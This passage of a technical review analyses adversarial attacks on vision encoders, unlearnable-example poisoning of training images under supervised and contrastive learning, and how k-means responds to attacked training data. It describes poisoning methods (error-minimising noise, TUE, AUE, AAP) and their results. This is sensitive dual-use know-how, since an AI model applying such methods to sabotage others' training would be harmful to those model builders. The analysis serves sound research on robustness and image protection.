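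The attack transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time. Attacks from DINOv2 succeeded on only about 31% of pictures against CLIP and 28% against Swin, and DINOv2 was also the hardest target. At first sight, DINOv2, which is self-supervised, behaves differently from the two encoders that learned from captions or labels.

The attack's low success rate on DINOv2 itself may explain much of that gap. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate on the surrogate gives about 0.56 between CLIP and Swin, 0.55 from DINOv2 to CLIP and 0.50 from DINOv2 to Swin. On this measure, DINOv2 is almost as good a surrogate as the others. This correction is rough, because the images that fooled the target may not be the ones that fooled the surrogate. With only two classes, distortion alone may also account for some of the successes.

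Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to the stability of its self-supervised features. But Pulfer and colleagues reduced DINOv2's classification accuracy to 0.1% using a 50-step attack with typical changes of only 2.5 grey levels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that large differences between encoders after five steps had vanished after fifty. Detection is a different task, so DINOv2 may be more robust there. A longer attack would help settle this. If it fooled the DINOv2 detector nearly every time and also transferred to about 55% of pictures, the training signal would explain very little of the gap.

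## Altered training images under supervised and contrastive learning

The attacks described so far alter images given to a trained model. Unlearnable examples are a form of poisoning in which training images are given small perturbations meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. The motive is usually defensive. Someone adds the perturbations to photographs before posting them online, so that a company that collects them without permission ends up with a poor model, while people can still view the photographs as before.

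An unlearnable example transfers if a perturbation computed for one training method also spoils training by another. The perturbation has to work on a model that hasn't been trained yet and cause errors on clean test images, whereas an attack on a finished model targets fixed weights and only has to cause an error on the perturbed image. The gradient formula of Demontis and colleagues can't predict whether unlearnable examples transfer, because it describes a small change to the input of one fixed target.

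### Noise that follows the labels

The standard method is error-minimising noise. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier f with weights θ and adjusts the perturbations δᵢ in alternation with it, both towards the same goal:

minimise Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) over θ and over every δᵢ within the budget.

This attack perturbs training images to lower the loss, whereas an attack on a finished classifier raises it. Once the loss is small, there is little left for training to correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that the weights of a network trained from scratch barely change when such perturbations are effective.

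Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested whether such noise also spoils contrastive learning. Their experiments, and those below unless stated otherwise, used CIFAR-10 and changed each colour value by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Error-minimising noise cut the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-18 from 93.8% to 14.7%, but that of SimCLR with a linear probe only from 90.0% to 89.8%. They also tested synthetic noise, which needs no surrogate and consists of hand-designed patterns that a linear classifier can easily sort by class. It cut supervised accuracy to 19.2% (about 14% in other parts of the paper) and left SimCLR at 88.9%. Neither kind of noise lowered the accuracy of MoCo or SimSiam, two other contrastive methods, by as much as one percentage point.

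Unlike many of the earlier experiments, these include controls with random noise. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, added uniform random noise within the same limits, and SimCLR's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.4%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, found that a supervised ResNet-18 reached 94.1% accuracy with random noise, compared with 94.5% on clean images. The collapse under supervised training therefore comes from the pattern in the noise rather than its size.

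A pattern added to training images can act as a shortcut from each image to its label. Suppose that someone adds a fixed arrangement of +8/255 and −8/255 to the 3,072 colour values of every horse in the training set, and the reverse arrangement to every aeroplane. If a linear classifier has weights of magnitude 0.05 whose signs match those of the horse pattern, the pattern adds 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05 = 4.8 to its output for a horse and −4.8 for an aeroplane. That corresponds to 99% confidence without any information about the animal or the aircraft. A clean test image doesn't contain the pattern, so the classifier has no basis for labelling it.

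A contrastive learner is instead given one altered copy of an image and has to find the other copy in a batch of, say, 512. If the batch covers ten classes equally, about 51 images carry the same pattern. An encoder that detected only the pattern could narrow the choice from 512 images to 51, which would lower its InfoNCE loss from ln 512 = 6.2 to about ln 51 = 3.9. To lower the loss further, it would have to use the details of the photograph that distinguish one horse from another.

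This can't be the whole explanation, because SimSiam pulls the two copies together without comparing them with other images. A class pattern that survived the random cropping and recolouring would be enough to match the copies. But SimSiam's accuracy rose slightly on error-minimising noise, from 90.6% to 91.4%, so the cropping and recolouring probably also destroy or weaken the pattern.

Ren and colleagues attribute the effect on supervised training to linear separability, meaning that a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by class. As evidence, they shuffled the perturbations among images of the same class. Synthetic noise kept its full effect, so the link between pattern and label was enough. Error-minimising noise lost some of its effect, with accuracy rising from 15.9% to 30.7%, so part of that effect depends on the particular image.

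Zhu and colleagues find the explanation incomplete. A linear classifier trained on images with error-minimising noise still reached 32% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 39% after clean training, so the example above overstates the damage to a real linear classifier. Autoregressive noise, which builds each pixel's change from those of its neighbours, is hard to separate linearly: a linear classifier fits only 42% of it, compared with 99% of error-minimising noise. Yet it still cuts a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17%. The shortcut may be one that a deeper network can compute but a linear classifier can't. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) reports that SimCLR still reaches 88.8% accuracy with autoregressive noise, so nonlinear shortcuts can also fail under contrastive learning.

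### Noise made against contrastive learning

In the contrastive poisoning attack of He et al., the attacker chooses noise that lowers the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss. The attacker computes the gradients through the random crops and colour changes so that the noise still works after them. The sample-wise version gives each image its own pattern and needs no labels. The class-wise version gives all images of a class the same pattern, so the attacker has to know the classes.

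The sample-wise version cut SimCLR's accuracy from 91.8% to 44.9%, and the class-wise version cut it to 68.0%. The noise gives the encoder an easy way to match two copies of an image. An encoder trained on class-wise noise produced almost identical feature vectors for two copies of a poisoned image, while its vectors for two copies of a clean image could be far apart. The class-wise version had a weaker effect, which fits the counting argument, because a pattern shared across a class can't identify a single image.

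The effect of the noise also varies between contrastive methods. Sample-wise noise made with SimCLR left MoCo at 82.0% accuracy and BYOL at 85.4%. Both methods match features from one encoder with those from a slowly updated copy, called a momentum encoder, which receives no gradient in normal training. When He and colleagues let the attacker's gradient pass through the momentum encoder, noise made with MoCo cut MoCo's accuracy to 55.1%, compared with 74.8% without that gradient. Class-wise noise made with SimCLR was weaker against SimCLR itself but more even across methods, leaving all three at 67–68%.

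Some versions of contrastive noise spoil supervised training, and others barely affect it. He and colleagues found that class-wise noise, whose patterns follow the labels, cut supervised accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, whichever contrastive method produced it. They conclude that contrastive poisoning works against both supervised and contrastive training, but they report supervised results only for this version. Ren and colleagues tested noise made without labels, and supervised accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.5%. Wang and colleagues found that supervised accuracy was 94.5% with noise made with SimCLR or MoCo, compared with 95.5% on clean images. The one exception in their results was noise made with BYOL, which cut supervised accuracy to 11.0% on CIFAR-10 but hardly affected it on CIFAR-100. A class-wise pattern in the CIFAR-10 noise would explain this, though they don't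 say that it had one.

### Attacks on both kinds of training

Ren and colleagues combined the two kinds of shortcut in a method they call Transferable Unlearnable Examples, or TUE. It lowers the contrastive loss and adds a penalty when the perturbations of different classes overlap. Let σᵢ be the average distance of the perturbations in class i from their mean, and dᵢⱼ the distance between the means of classes i and j. The penalty is the average over all pairs of classes of

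(σᵢ + σⱼ) / dᵢⱼ.

If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their means are 2 apart, the ratio is 1. Moving the means 8 apart lowers the ratio to 0.25. The perturbations can still differ from image to image, which the contrastive shortcut needs. Each class also stays in its own region, which gives supervised training a shortcut to the label.

The table shows their results. They made a separate version of the contrastive noise and the TUE noise with each contrastive method and tested each version on the same method, so the supervised column gives a range across these versions.

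| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Error-minimising noise | 14.7% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| Contrastive noise without labels | 92.6–93.5% | 47.8% | 44.2% | 30.4% |
| TUE | 10.0–10.7% | 52.4% | 63.4% | 35.6% |

TUE loses some of its effect on contrastive learning but gains the full effect on supervised training. It is less effective when the model is trained with a different contrastive method from the one used to make TUE. Wang and colleagues found that TUE made with SimCLR left MoCo at 71.2% accuracy and BYOL at 79.5%. They also failed to reproduce TUE's strongest result against contrastive learning. TUE made with SimSiam left SimSiam at 81.8%, not the 35.6% originally reported. On CIFAR-100, their figure of 10.3% was much closer to the original 6.2%.

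Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) and augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) are two attacks based on supervised training. AUE adds error-minimising noise to the training images. It generates the noise with a surrogate classifier trained on images altered by the strong crops, colour changes and greyscale conversions of contrastive learning. AAP applies the same augmentations to adversarial poisoning, which uses a trained classifier to perturb each training image towards a wrong class but keeps its correct label. For example, every image of a horse might carry the non-robust features of a ship. The untargeted version only pushes the image away from its own class.

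| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| TUE made with MoCo | 10.1% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 9.5% | 48.4% | 53.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| AAP, targeted | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 42.1% |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7% | 32.3% | 23.2% | 35.5% | 34.1% |

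Someone who has collected protected photographs can try every method and keep the best model, so the highest accuracy in each row matters most. For untargeted AAP, it is 35.5%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, all five methods reached 7.5% or less when trained on images altered with AUE, compared with 62% to 78% on clean images. Both attacks also take less computation because neither has to optimise a contrastive loss. AUE took 2.7 hours to compute for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 8.5 hours for TUE made with MoCo.

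In a 2026 successor, Zhu and colleagues perturb images so that features within each class are as similar as possible, which cut supervised accuracy to 10.0%. A variant with contrastive augmentations reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 52.8%, only slightly below the 56.3% for TUE in the same test. They give no supervised result for that variant.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the protection is weaker when supervised training starts from a pretrained network. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 82.7% accuracy after training on TUE images, close to the 84.1% it reached with clean ones, and 61.8% with error-minimising noise. A network that already has useful features relies less on the shortcut. The paper's remedy, which ties each pattern to a wrong class during construction, lowered the accuracy to 14.4%. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low-pass filter, which removes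 fine detail from the training images, undoes much of the effect of TUE and other existing methods.

### The probe is a supervised learner too

Adversarial poisoning appears to break the rule that supervised noise fails against contrastive learning only when the linear probe is also trained on poisoned images. The probe learns with labels even when the encoder doesn't. Wang et al. trained it on the poisoned images, which gave the 48.4% accuracy for SimCLR in the table above. SimCLR's accuracy was 81.5% when He et al. used clean images for the probe.

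| Images for training SimCLR | Clean probe (He and colleagues) | Poisoned probe (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Error-minimising noise | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 81.5% | 48.4% targeted, 41.5% untargeted |
| Contrastive noise, sample-wise | 44.9% | 38.7% |

Each study generated its own noise, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. But Wang and colleagues also fitted both kinds of probe to the same encoders and found the same pattern. A clean probe recovered accuracy after adversarial poisoning, AUE and AAP, but made little difference after contrastive poisoning and TUE.

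Most of the apparent transfer of adversarial poisoning comes from its effect on the probe. The noise shifts the features of each class in a consistent way, and the probe learns the shift instead of the class. The encoder still represents clean images well enough for another probe to classify them. Contrastive noise, however, damages the encoder itself. A SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 16.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a clean probe, compared with 47.2% for one trained on clean images.

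Wang and colleagues defend fitting the probe to altered images by arguing that the collector has only the published images, which are all altered. This is reasonable for someone building a classifier from those images alone, but it doesn't apply to a developer who downloads the finished encoder and fits a probe to their own clean data.

### How far augmentation explains the difference

Supervised training usually alters images mildly, by flipping them and shifting the crop. Contrastive training also changes their size and colours and converts some to greyscale. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of these alterations while making AUE and then trained SimCLR in the usual way.

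| Strength of augmentation while making the noise | SimCLR accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 64.1% |
| 0.4 | 56.7% |
| 0.6 | 52.4% |

Greyscale conversion alone, at a strength of 0.6, lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 58.7%, about four fifths of the total drop. Colour changes alone lowered it to 79.4%, while stronger cropping alone made the attack less effective. A plausible reason for the greyscale result is that ordinary error-minimising noise often marks a class with a faint tint, which disappears when the image turns grey. For targeted AAP, greyscale made almost no difference, and cropping helped most.

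Strong augmentation can also overcome the effect of the noise when the learner has labels. Zhu and colleagues trained supervised networks with UEraser, a set of augmentations designed to counter unlearnable examples. Accuracy on error-minimising noise rose from 24.2% to 91.4%, close to the 93.3% that the same training reached on clean images. These networks still trained with labels, so removing labels isn't necessary to avoid the shortcut. But accuracy on TUE also rose to 92.6%, even though TUE withstands SimCLR's augmentations. The outcome therefore depends on which alterations the noise withstands, as well as on their strength. Supervised training with exactly SimCLR's augmentations, on the same error-minimising noise, would be a cleaner test.

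Augmentation therefore explains much of why error-minimising noise fails against SimCLR, but not the difference between the probes. AUE remains effective under the augmentations, yet a clean probe still avoids most of its effect. Noise seems to damage the encoder itself only when it is built using the contrastive loss.

Noise made for only supervised or only contrastive training does little harm to the other. Error-minimising noise lowers SimCLR's accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and contrastive noise made without labels usually lowers supervised accuracy by about one. An attacker can adapt contrastive noise to supervised training more easily than the reverse. Adding a common pattern for each class to contrastive noise brings supervised accuracy down to chance. Making supervised noise with stronger augmentations brings SimCLR down to between 32% and 52%, still well above chance,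 and a clean probe recovers part of the loss. Contrastive learning also takes a larger perturbation to disrupt. At a perturbation size of 2/255, AUE cut supervised accuracy to 34.5% but left SimCLR at 84.8%.

The order reverses when some of the training images are clean. When the adversarial share fell from 100% to 95%, supervised accuracy under AUE rose from 18.9% to 75.6%, while SimCLR accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 69.7%. A few clean, labeled images are apparently enough for supervised training to use the content of the photographs. Training on images with contrastive noise can even give lower accuracy than leaving those images out. When He and colleagues poisoned 80% of the images with sample-wise noise, SimCLR reached 72.2%, compared with 78.6% when it trained on only the clean 20%.

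## How the share of attacked samples changes what k-means learns

Leaving a few training images clean can greatly improve clustering accuracy too. When Omari and colleagues raised the adversarial share η for k-means from 5/6 to 1, accuracy on clean handwritten digits fell from 88.7% to 41.5%. They argue that unsupervised models are sensitive to the sample distribution because they have no labels. The k-means objective does depend on that distribution, but the accuracy of a model trained with labels can collapse in the same way.

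### What enters the objective

Given points x₁, …, xₘ, k-means looks for centroids u₁, …, u_k that make

(1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − uⱼ‖²

as small as possible. This is the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centroid. Koyuncu (2020), in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*, lets the number of points grow without limit, which turns the average into

∫ minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖² p(x) dx,

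where p(x) is the density of the data at x. Once the user has chosen k, the best centroids depend only on p. If one part of the data becomes twice as common relative to the rest, its distances count twice as much.

Suppose that 100 points lie at 5 on a line, 100 lie at 9 and n lie at 0, and that k-means has two clusters. If the points at 5 join those at 9, the shared centroid is at 7, and the total squared distance is 200 × 2² = 800, whatever n is. If they join the points at 0 instead, the total is

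25 × 100n / (n + 100).

With n = 100 this comes to 1,250, so the middle group joins the 9s. With n = 25 it comes to 500, so the middle group joins the 0s. The best grouping changes when n drops from 48 to 47. Deleting 53 of the 100 points at 0 therefore changes which cluster the 100 points at 5 belong to, although no point at 5 or 9 has moved.

At n = 25, the winning grouping has clusters of 125 and 100 points, while the alternative has 25 and 200. This fits the account in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) that k-means assumes round clusters with roughly equal numbers of points and may group by undesirable features when the data don't have such clusters.

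A classifier trained on labels that group the 5s with the 9s doesn't have this problem. Any border between 0 and 5 classifies every training point correctly, and the widest-margin border is at 2.5 for any n. If the labels group the 5s with the 0s, the border has to lie between 5 and 9, again for any n. K-means with three clusters would also be unaffected by n, since each group would get its own centroid.

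The result also depends on where the algorithm starts, because k-means adjusts its centroids step by step and can stop before it reaches the best grouping. Suppose it has found the centroids 0 and 7 with n = 100, and n then drops to 25. The points at 5 are still closer to 7 than to 0, so k-means keeps the same grouping, even though the other grouping would now have a sum of squared distances that is 300 lower. Starting from old centroids can therefore preserve a grouping that is no longer the best one for the new data.

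### Where the centroids go

When k is large, k-means places more centroids where the data are denser. Koyuncu gives the rule for d-dimensional data: the density of centroids is proportional to

p(x)^(d/(d+2)).

*EMS Coreset* (2026) traces this result to a 1979 theorem by Gersho, which assumes that the data have a bounded, continuous density on a closed, bounded region. In one dimension the exponent is 1/3, so a region with eight times the density gets only twice as many centroids per unit of length. In ten dimensions it gets 5.7 times as many per unit of volume, and in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it gets almost exactly eight times as many. So rare kinds of input get few centroids, though somewhat more than their share of the data when d is small.

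*MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sound recordings, uses this flattening to even out its data. It clusters the recordings, clusters the resulting centroids, and repeats until it has four layers, of 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 clusters. Each round makes the distribution of centroids more even. It then draws recordings from across the hierarchy, so that common sounds don't dominate the collection.

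Not all clustering methods respond to proportions. *Weighted Clustering* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2012) analysed when clustering methods react to weights on the data points. Giving a point a weight of 4 has the same effect on k-means as adding three more copies of it, because each copy contributes its own squared distance. Extra copies don't affect single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, because a copy creates no new distance between groups. In the example above, single linkage merges the 5s with the 9s, which are 4 away, rather than with the 0s, which are 5 away, so it gives the same two clusters for n = 1 and n = 1,000.

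A method that ignores proportions can still be sensitive to its data. If one point is added at 15, the widest gap is between 9 and 15, so single linkage puts that point in its own cluster and all the others together. At n = 100, k-means keeps its grouping, and one centroid moves from 7 to 7.04. Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) proved in *Clustering Oligarchies* that this contrast holds more generally. As few as k − 1 added points can radically change the output of common linkage methods, even on well-separated data, whereas a small added set has little influence on k-means if the original clusters are well separated and similar in size.

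Their bound for k-means limits the fraction of pairs of original points that change from being together to being apart, or the reverse:

(8/α²) × (1 + 4r/s²) + 2kβ².

Here r is the number of added points divided by the number of original ones, and β is the largest cluster's share of the original data. The largest cluster has diameter s, on a scale where the whole space has diameter 1, and points in different clusters are more than α times as far apart as points in the same cluster. With 100 equal clusters, s = 0.1 and α = 8, adding one point per thousand original points can change at most about 20% of pairs. With as many added points as original ones, the formula gives about 50, which sets no limit because a fraction can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore covers small additions to data with well-separated clusters, but not a training set in which half of the images carry perturbations.

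The starting centroids also matter. Ackerman and colleagues showed that the usual k-means algorithm is similarly robust when it starts from randomly chosen data points. When it starts from points chosen to be as far apart as possible, adding a few data points can again change the result radically.

### When labels make the input distribution irrelevant

Supervised models depend on the sample distribution too. In covariate shift, training and test inputs have different distributions, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed how this affects maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

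When training and test inputs are distributed differently, the best way to fit a model depends on whether it is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true label probabilities. If it is, ordinary maximum likelihood is still optimal in the limit of unlimited data. If it is not, weighting each training sample by the density of its input in the test data divided by the density in the training data helps.

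Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the first half. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ any others. For a single input x, the average log-probability that the model gives to the label is lower under θ than under θ* by

KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative. So θ* is at least as good as θ at every x, and it remains at least as good after averaging over any distribution of inputs. K-means has nothing like θ*. The ideal centroid for a point lies exactly on that point, so points in different places compete for a limited number of centroids, and their proportions affect the outcome.

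*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates misspecification with a straight line fitted to a quadratic function. If y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, its slope is 5. The line fitted on the lower range predicts 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Fitting a parabola recovers x² from either range.

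Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that misspecification also matters for kernel ridge regression, which can fit much more complicated functions. Without weights, the method converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for the test inputs. They suggest that models with very many parameters, such as large neural networks, are closer to correctly specified and therefore less sensitive to the shift. They also cite an experiment in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training but lost its effect once the network had separated the classes.

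With limited data, the training distribution matters even for a correct model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show that once the sample is large enough, the excess error is at most proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much inputs from the training and test distributions reveal about the parameters, and n is the number of training samples. For a line through the origin with normally distributed noise, the trace is the average squared test input divided by the average squared training input. If test inputs are typically ten times as large as training inputs, the trace is 100 instead of 1, and matching the error bound takes 100 times as much data. No method can do better than this in general, apart from a constant factor.

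If the training inputs carry no information about some parameter, I_S has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds. A correctly specified model therefore keeps the guarantee when its training data has unusual proportions, but not when the data completely lacks the inputs needed to determine its parameters.

Training on attacked images may not be covariate shift. An attacked picture of a 4 keeps the label 4, but at ε = 1 it may look exactly like a clean 9. The same pixels would then have different label probabilities in the clean and attacked data, so these theorems wouldn't apply. Covariate shift is a more reasonable description at small ε, where attacked images still look like their original class.

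### Training k-means on attacked images

The adversarial training procedure of Omari and colleagues starts by fitting k-means to the clean training images. It then picks a random fraction η of them and leaves the rest clean. With β steps in total, step s consists of the following:

1. Set the budget to ε = s/β.
2. Attack the chosen images with the iterated fast gradient sign method, using the ResNet-18 trained on digits.
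3. Fit k-means to the attacked and clean images together, starting from the previous step's centroids.

By default, η is 1/2 and β is 40, so the budget ε rises from 1/40 to 1. Every step attacks the same images, starting from the clean originals. The last training set therefore contains only clean images and images attacked at ε = 1. K-means can retain what it learned from the weaker attacks only through the centroids carried over from earlier steps.

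K-means is trained without labels, but the attacks in these experiments used the true labels. Omari and colleagues say that the procedure could instead use the cluster numbers from k-means, with a suitable attack or a surrogate trained to imitate k-means.

As the training budget rose, accuracy on attacked MNIST images increased from 43% to 80%, while accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 90%. On Fashion-MNIST, attacked accuracy rose from 38% to 74%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. All the test attacks used ε = 1, which is so large that it is doubtful whether these tests measure robustness to small changes.

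Omari and colleagues also tried other values of η with a single step to ε = 1. The table shows average accuracies over 30 runs. Dashes mark results that they plot without giving a number.

| η | Steps | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 89.9% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 67.4% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 89.1% | 74.3% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| 5/6 | 1 | 88.7% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
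| 1 | 1 | 41.5% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 62.4% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 90% | 80% | 78% | 74% |
| 1 | 40 | – | 84% | – | 75% |

A single step provides most of the benefit. At η = 1/2, it raises attacked accuracy on MNIST by about 30 points, to 73.3%, and the gradual schedule adds about seven more. Both schedules end with the same mixture of clean and attacked images, so the extra points must come from the starting centroids or the additional rounds of fitting, rather than the final sample distribution.

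The starting centroids are a plausible cause. After a small increase in the budget, an attacked image has usually not moved far, so the centroids can adjust. After a jump from 0 to 1, many centroids start far from the attacked images, and k-means may settle on a poor grouping. This would also explain why attacked accuracy drops between η = 5/6 and η = 1 in the one-step results, even though k-means trains on more attacked images at η = 1. With 40 steps, fully attacked training data gave the highest attacked accuracies in the table. The one-step results at η = 1 also varied the most between runs.

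Omari and colleagues tested the carry-over by running the 40 steps without it. They report that carrying the centroids over clearly stabilises accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but they show the comparison only as curves. Without the carry-over, each step has to find a grouping from scratch, and the weaker attacks can't influence the last step.

### Missing coverage

As η rises from 1/2 to 5/6, k-means loses some clean accuracy but gains more attacked accuracy. On MNIST, it loses 1.2 points and gains 5.1, and on Fashion-MNIST, it loses 1.6 and gains 3.5. As η rises from 5/6 to 1, clean accuracy falls by 47 points on MNIST and 58 on Fashion-MNIST.

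A small example reproduces this pattern. Suppose that clean points of class A lie at 0 on a line and clean points of class B lie at 10, and that the attack moves A points to 6 and B points to 4. If k-means trains on the attacked copies alone, its two centroids are at 4 and 6, and majority vote labels them B and A. Every attacked copy is then classified correctly, but every clean point is misclassified, because A points at 0 are nearest to the centroid labeled B and B points at 10 are nearest to the one labeled A. Extra clusters wouldn't help, because the training data occupy only two positions.

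Labels don't prevent this. A classifier with a single threshold, trained on the same attacked copies, learns that B lies below 5 and A above it, so it gets every attacked copy right and every clean point wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, produces the same result, although it can represent much more complicated borders.

If half of the training points are clean, the data from left to right are A at 0, B at 4, A at 6 and B at 10. With four clusters, k-means gives each group its own centroid and gets every point right. With two clusters, it joins 0 with 4 and 6 with 10. Each cluster is then half A and half B, so half of the points are wrong whichever label each cluster gets. A threshold classifier trained with labels can do better by assigning everything below 2 to A and everything above 2 to B. It then misclassifies only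 the attacked A points at 6, which are a quarter of the data.

With two clusters, the result also depends sharply on η. If fewer than half of the points are attacked copies, the clean points outnumber them in both clusters and determine the clusters' names, so all clean points are classified correctly and all attacked copies incorrectly. If more than half are attacked copies, the reverse happens. With four clusters, k-means classifies every point correctly for any η strictly between 0 and 1. So a lack of labels reduces accuracy when there are too few clusters to keep the groups apart.

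The k-means model in the experiments had 856 clusters. Suppose that clean and attacked images formed two separate regions of the same shape and that the data varied in effectively ten dimensions. By the density rule, the clean region would get 428 centroids at η = 1/2, about 180 at η = 5/6 and none at η = 1. In Koyuncu's theory, the average squared distance to the nearest centroid is proportional to k^(−2/d), so going from 856 centroids to 180 would increase it by only about 37% for clean images. This estimate is rough because the rule assumes a very large number of centroids and real attacked images may overlap with clean ones. But it shows why clean accuracy can stay nearly constant up to η = 5/6 and then collapse.

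Missing coverage therefore best explains the collapse, because the last training set, at η = 1, contains no clean images. On MNIST, accuracy falls to 41.5%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so many clean digits remain close to a correctly labelled centroid. On Fashion-MNIST, it falls to 17.5%, not far above chance. Omari and colleagues report no values of η between 5/6 and 1, but if coverage is the explanation, including a few per cent of clean images should restore much of the lost accuracy.

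### Controls for the role of labels

Omari and colleagues didn't train a supervised model on the same mixtures, so their results can't show that k-means is more sensitive to η than a labelled classifier would be. Adversarial poisoning comes close to the missing control. Its targeted version reduced a supervised network's accuracy to chance with a budget of only 8/255, even though every training image kept its correct label. Correct labels therefore don't protect a model whose training images are all perturbed.

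The comparison isn't exact, since the datasets, budgets and attacks differ. A better control would be to train a ResNet-18 on the same images as k-means at every value of η. A nearest-neighbour classifier would also help, because it compares images by pixel distance, like k-means, but uses labels. If its accuracy collapsed at η = 1 and recovered at η = 5/6, the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning would explain little of the k-means result.

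The accuracies on attacked images also need a control, because the attack uses each test image's true label to decide which class to push the image away from. If the ResNet-18 tends to produce similar perturbations for images with the same label, the perturbation itself can reveal the class, like the class-wise patterns in unlearnable examples. K-means could then group attacked images partly by their perturbations, and the 84% accuracy on attacked MNIST images at η = 1 would overstate how well it recognises damaged digits. Attacking the test images with randomly chosen labels would show whether this happens.

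Omari and colleagues also did not design an attack against the retrained centroids. They generated all their attacks from the same unchanged ResNet-18, so the perturbations in training and testing came from the same source. An attacker who knows the new centroids can target the nearest cluster with a different label.

In the example with classes A and B, retraining makes such an attack easier. Before retraining, the centroids are at 0 and 10, and an A point has to move more than 5 to get the wrong name. After retraining on half clean and half attacked samples, the centroids are at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and a move of slightly more than 2 is enough. K-means now correctly classifies points shifted by 6, as in the original attack, but misclassifies A points shifted by 3 in the same direction. Real images may behave differently, but the same could happen after the 40-step training, because its last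 training set contains no images attacked at intermediate budgets. The reported tests would not show this because they all use ε = 1.

### Supervised training on attacked images alone

The collapse at η = 1 may seem odd to anyone who knows supervised adversarial training, where it is standard to train only on attacked images. As Omari and colleagues describe it, the aim is to find parameters θ that solve

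min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ)],

where δ can be any perturbation within the budget. No separate term for clean images appears, so in the terminology used for k-means this is training with η = 1.

In adversarial training, the attack targets the model being trained. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on the clean image, and lowering it also limits the clean loss. In the example, the threshold classifier trained on copies at 4 and 6 is wrong about clean A points at 0. An attacker who targets that classifier can leave those points where they are, and the next round of training will then include them. Practical attacks only approximate the worst case, but they respond to the model's current errors. The perturbations used to train k-means came from a fixed network, so they did not correct the errors k-means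 made in this way.

The size of the attacker's budget also limits how accurate a classifier can be. If an attacker can move each point by at most 3, A points stay between −3 and 3 and B points between 7 and 13, so a threshold at 5 classifies them all correctly. With a budget of 6, the two ranges overlap between 4 and 6, and no classifier can label every possible attacked point correctly. At ε = 1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the ranges of all classes coincide, so even a perfectly trained classifier could do no better than chance against the worst perturbations.

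Supervised studies usually allow much smaller perturbations. The defended CIFAR-10 classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues attacked at 8/255 were only about six points less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Their defences vary, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacked images, but the loss is much smaller than the collapse seen with k-means.

K-means might also avoid the collapse if the perturbation budget were smaller. If the attack in the example shifts each point by 3 instead of 6, the attacked copies lie at 3 and 7. K-means trained on those copies alone still puts its border at 5 and gets every clean point right. Repeating the η = 1 experiment on MNIST at ε = 0.1 or 0.25 would show how much of the collapse comes from the size of the perturbations.

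## Poisoned data in clustering and network monitoring

In the k-means experiments, accuracy on clean images collapsed only when every training image had been attacked. An outside attacker rarely controls that much data, but can disrupt some clustering methods by adding a few samples, or sometimes by moving just one.

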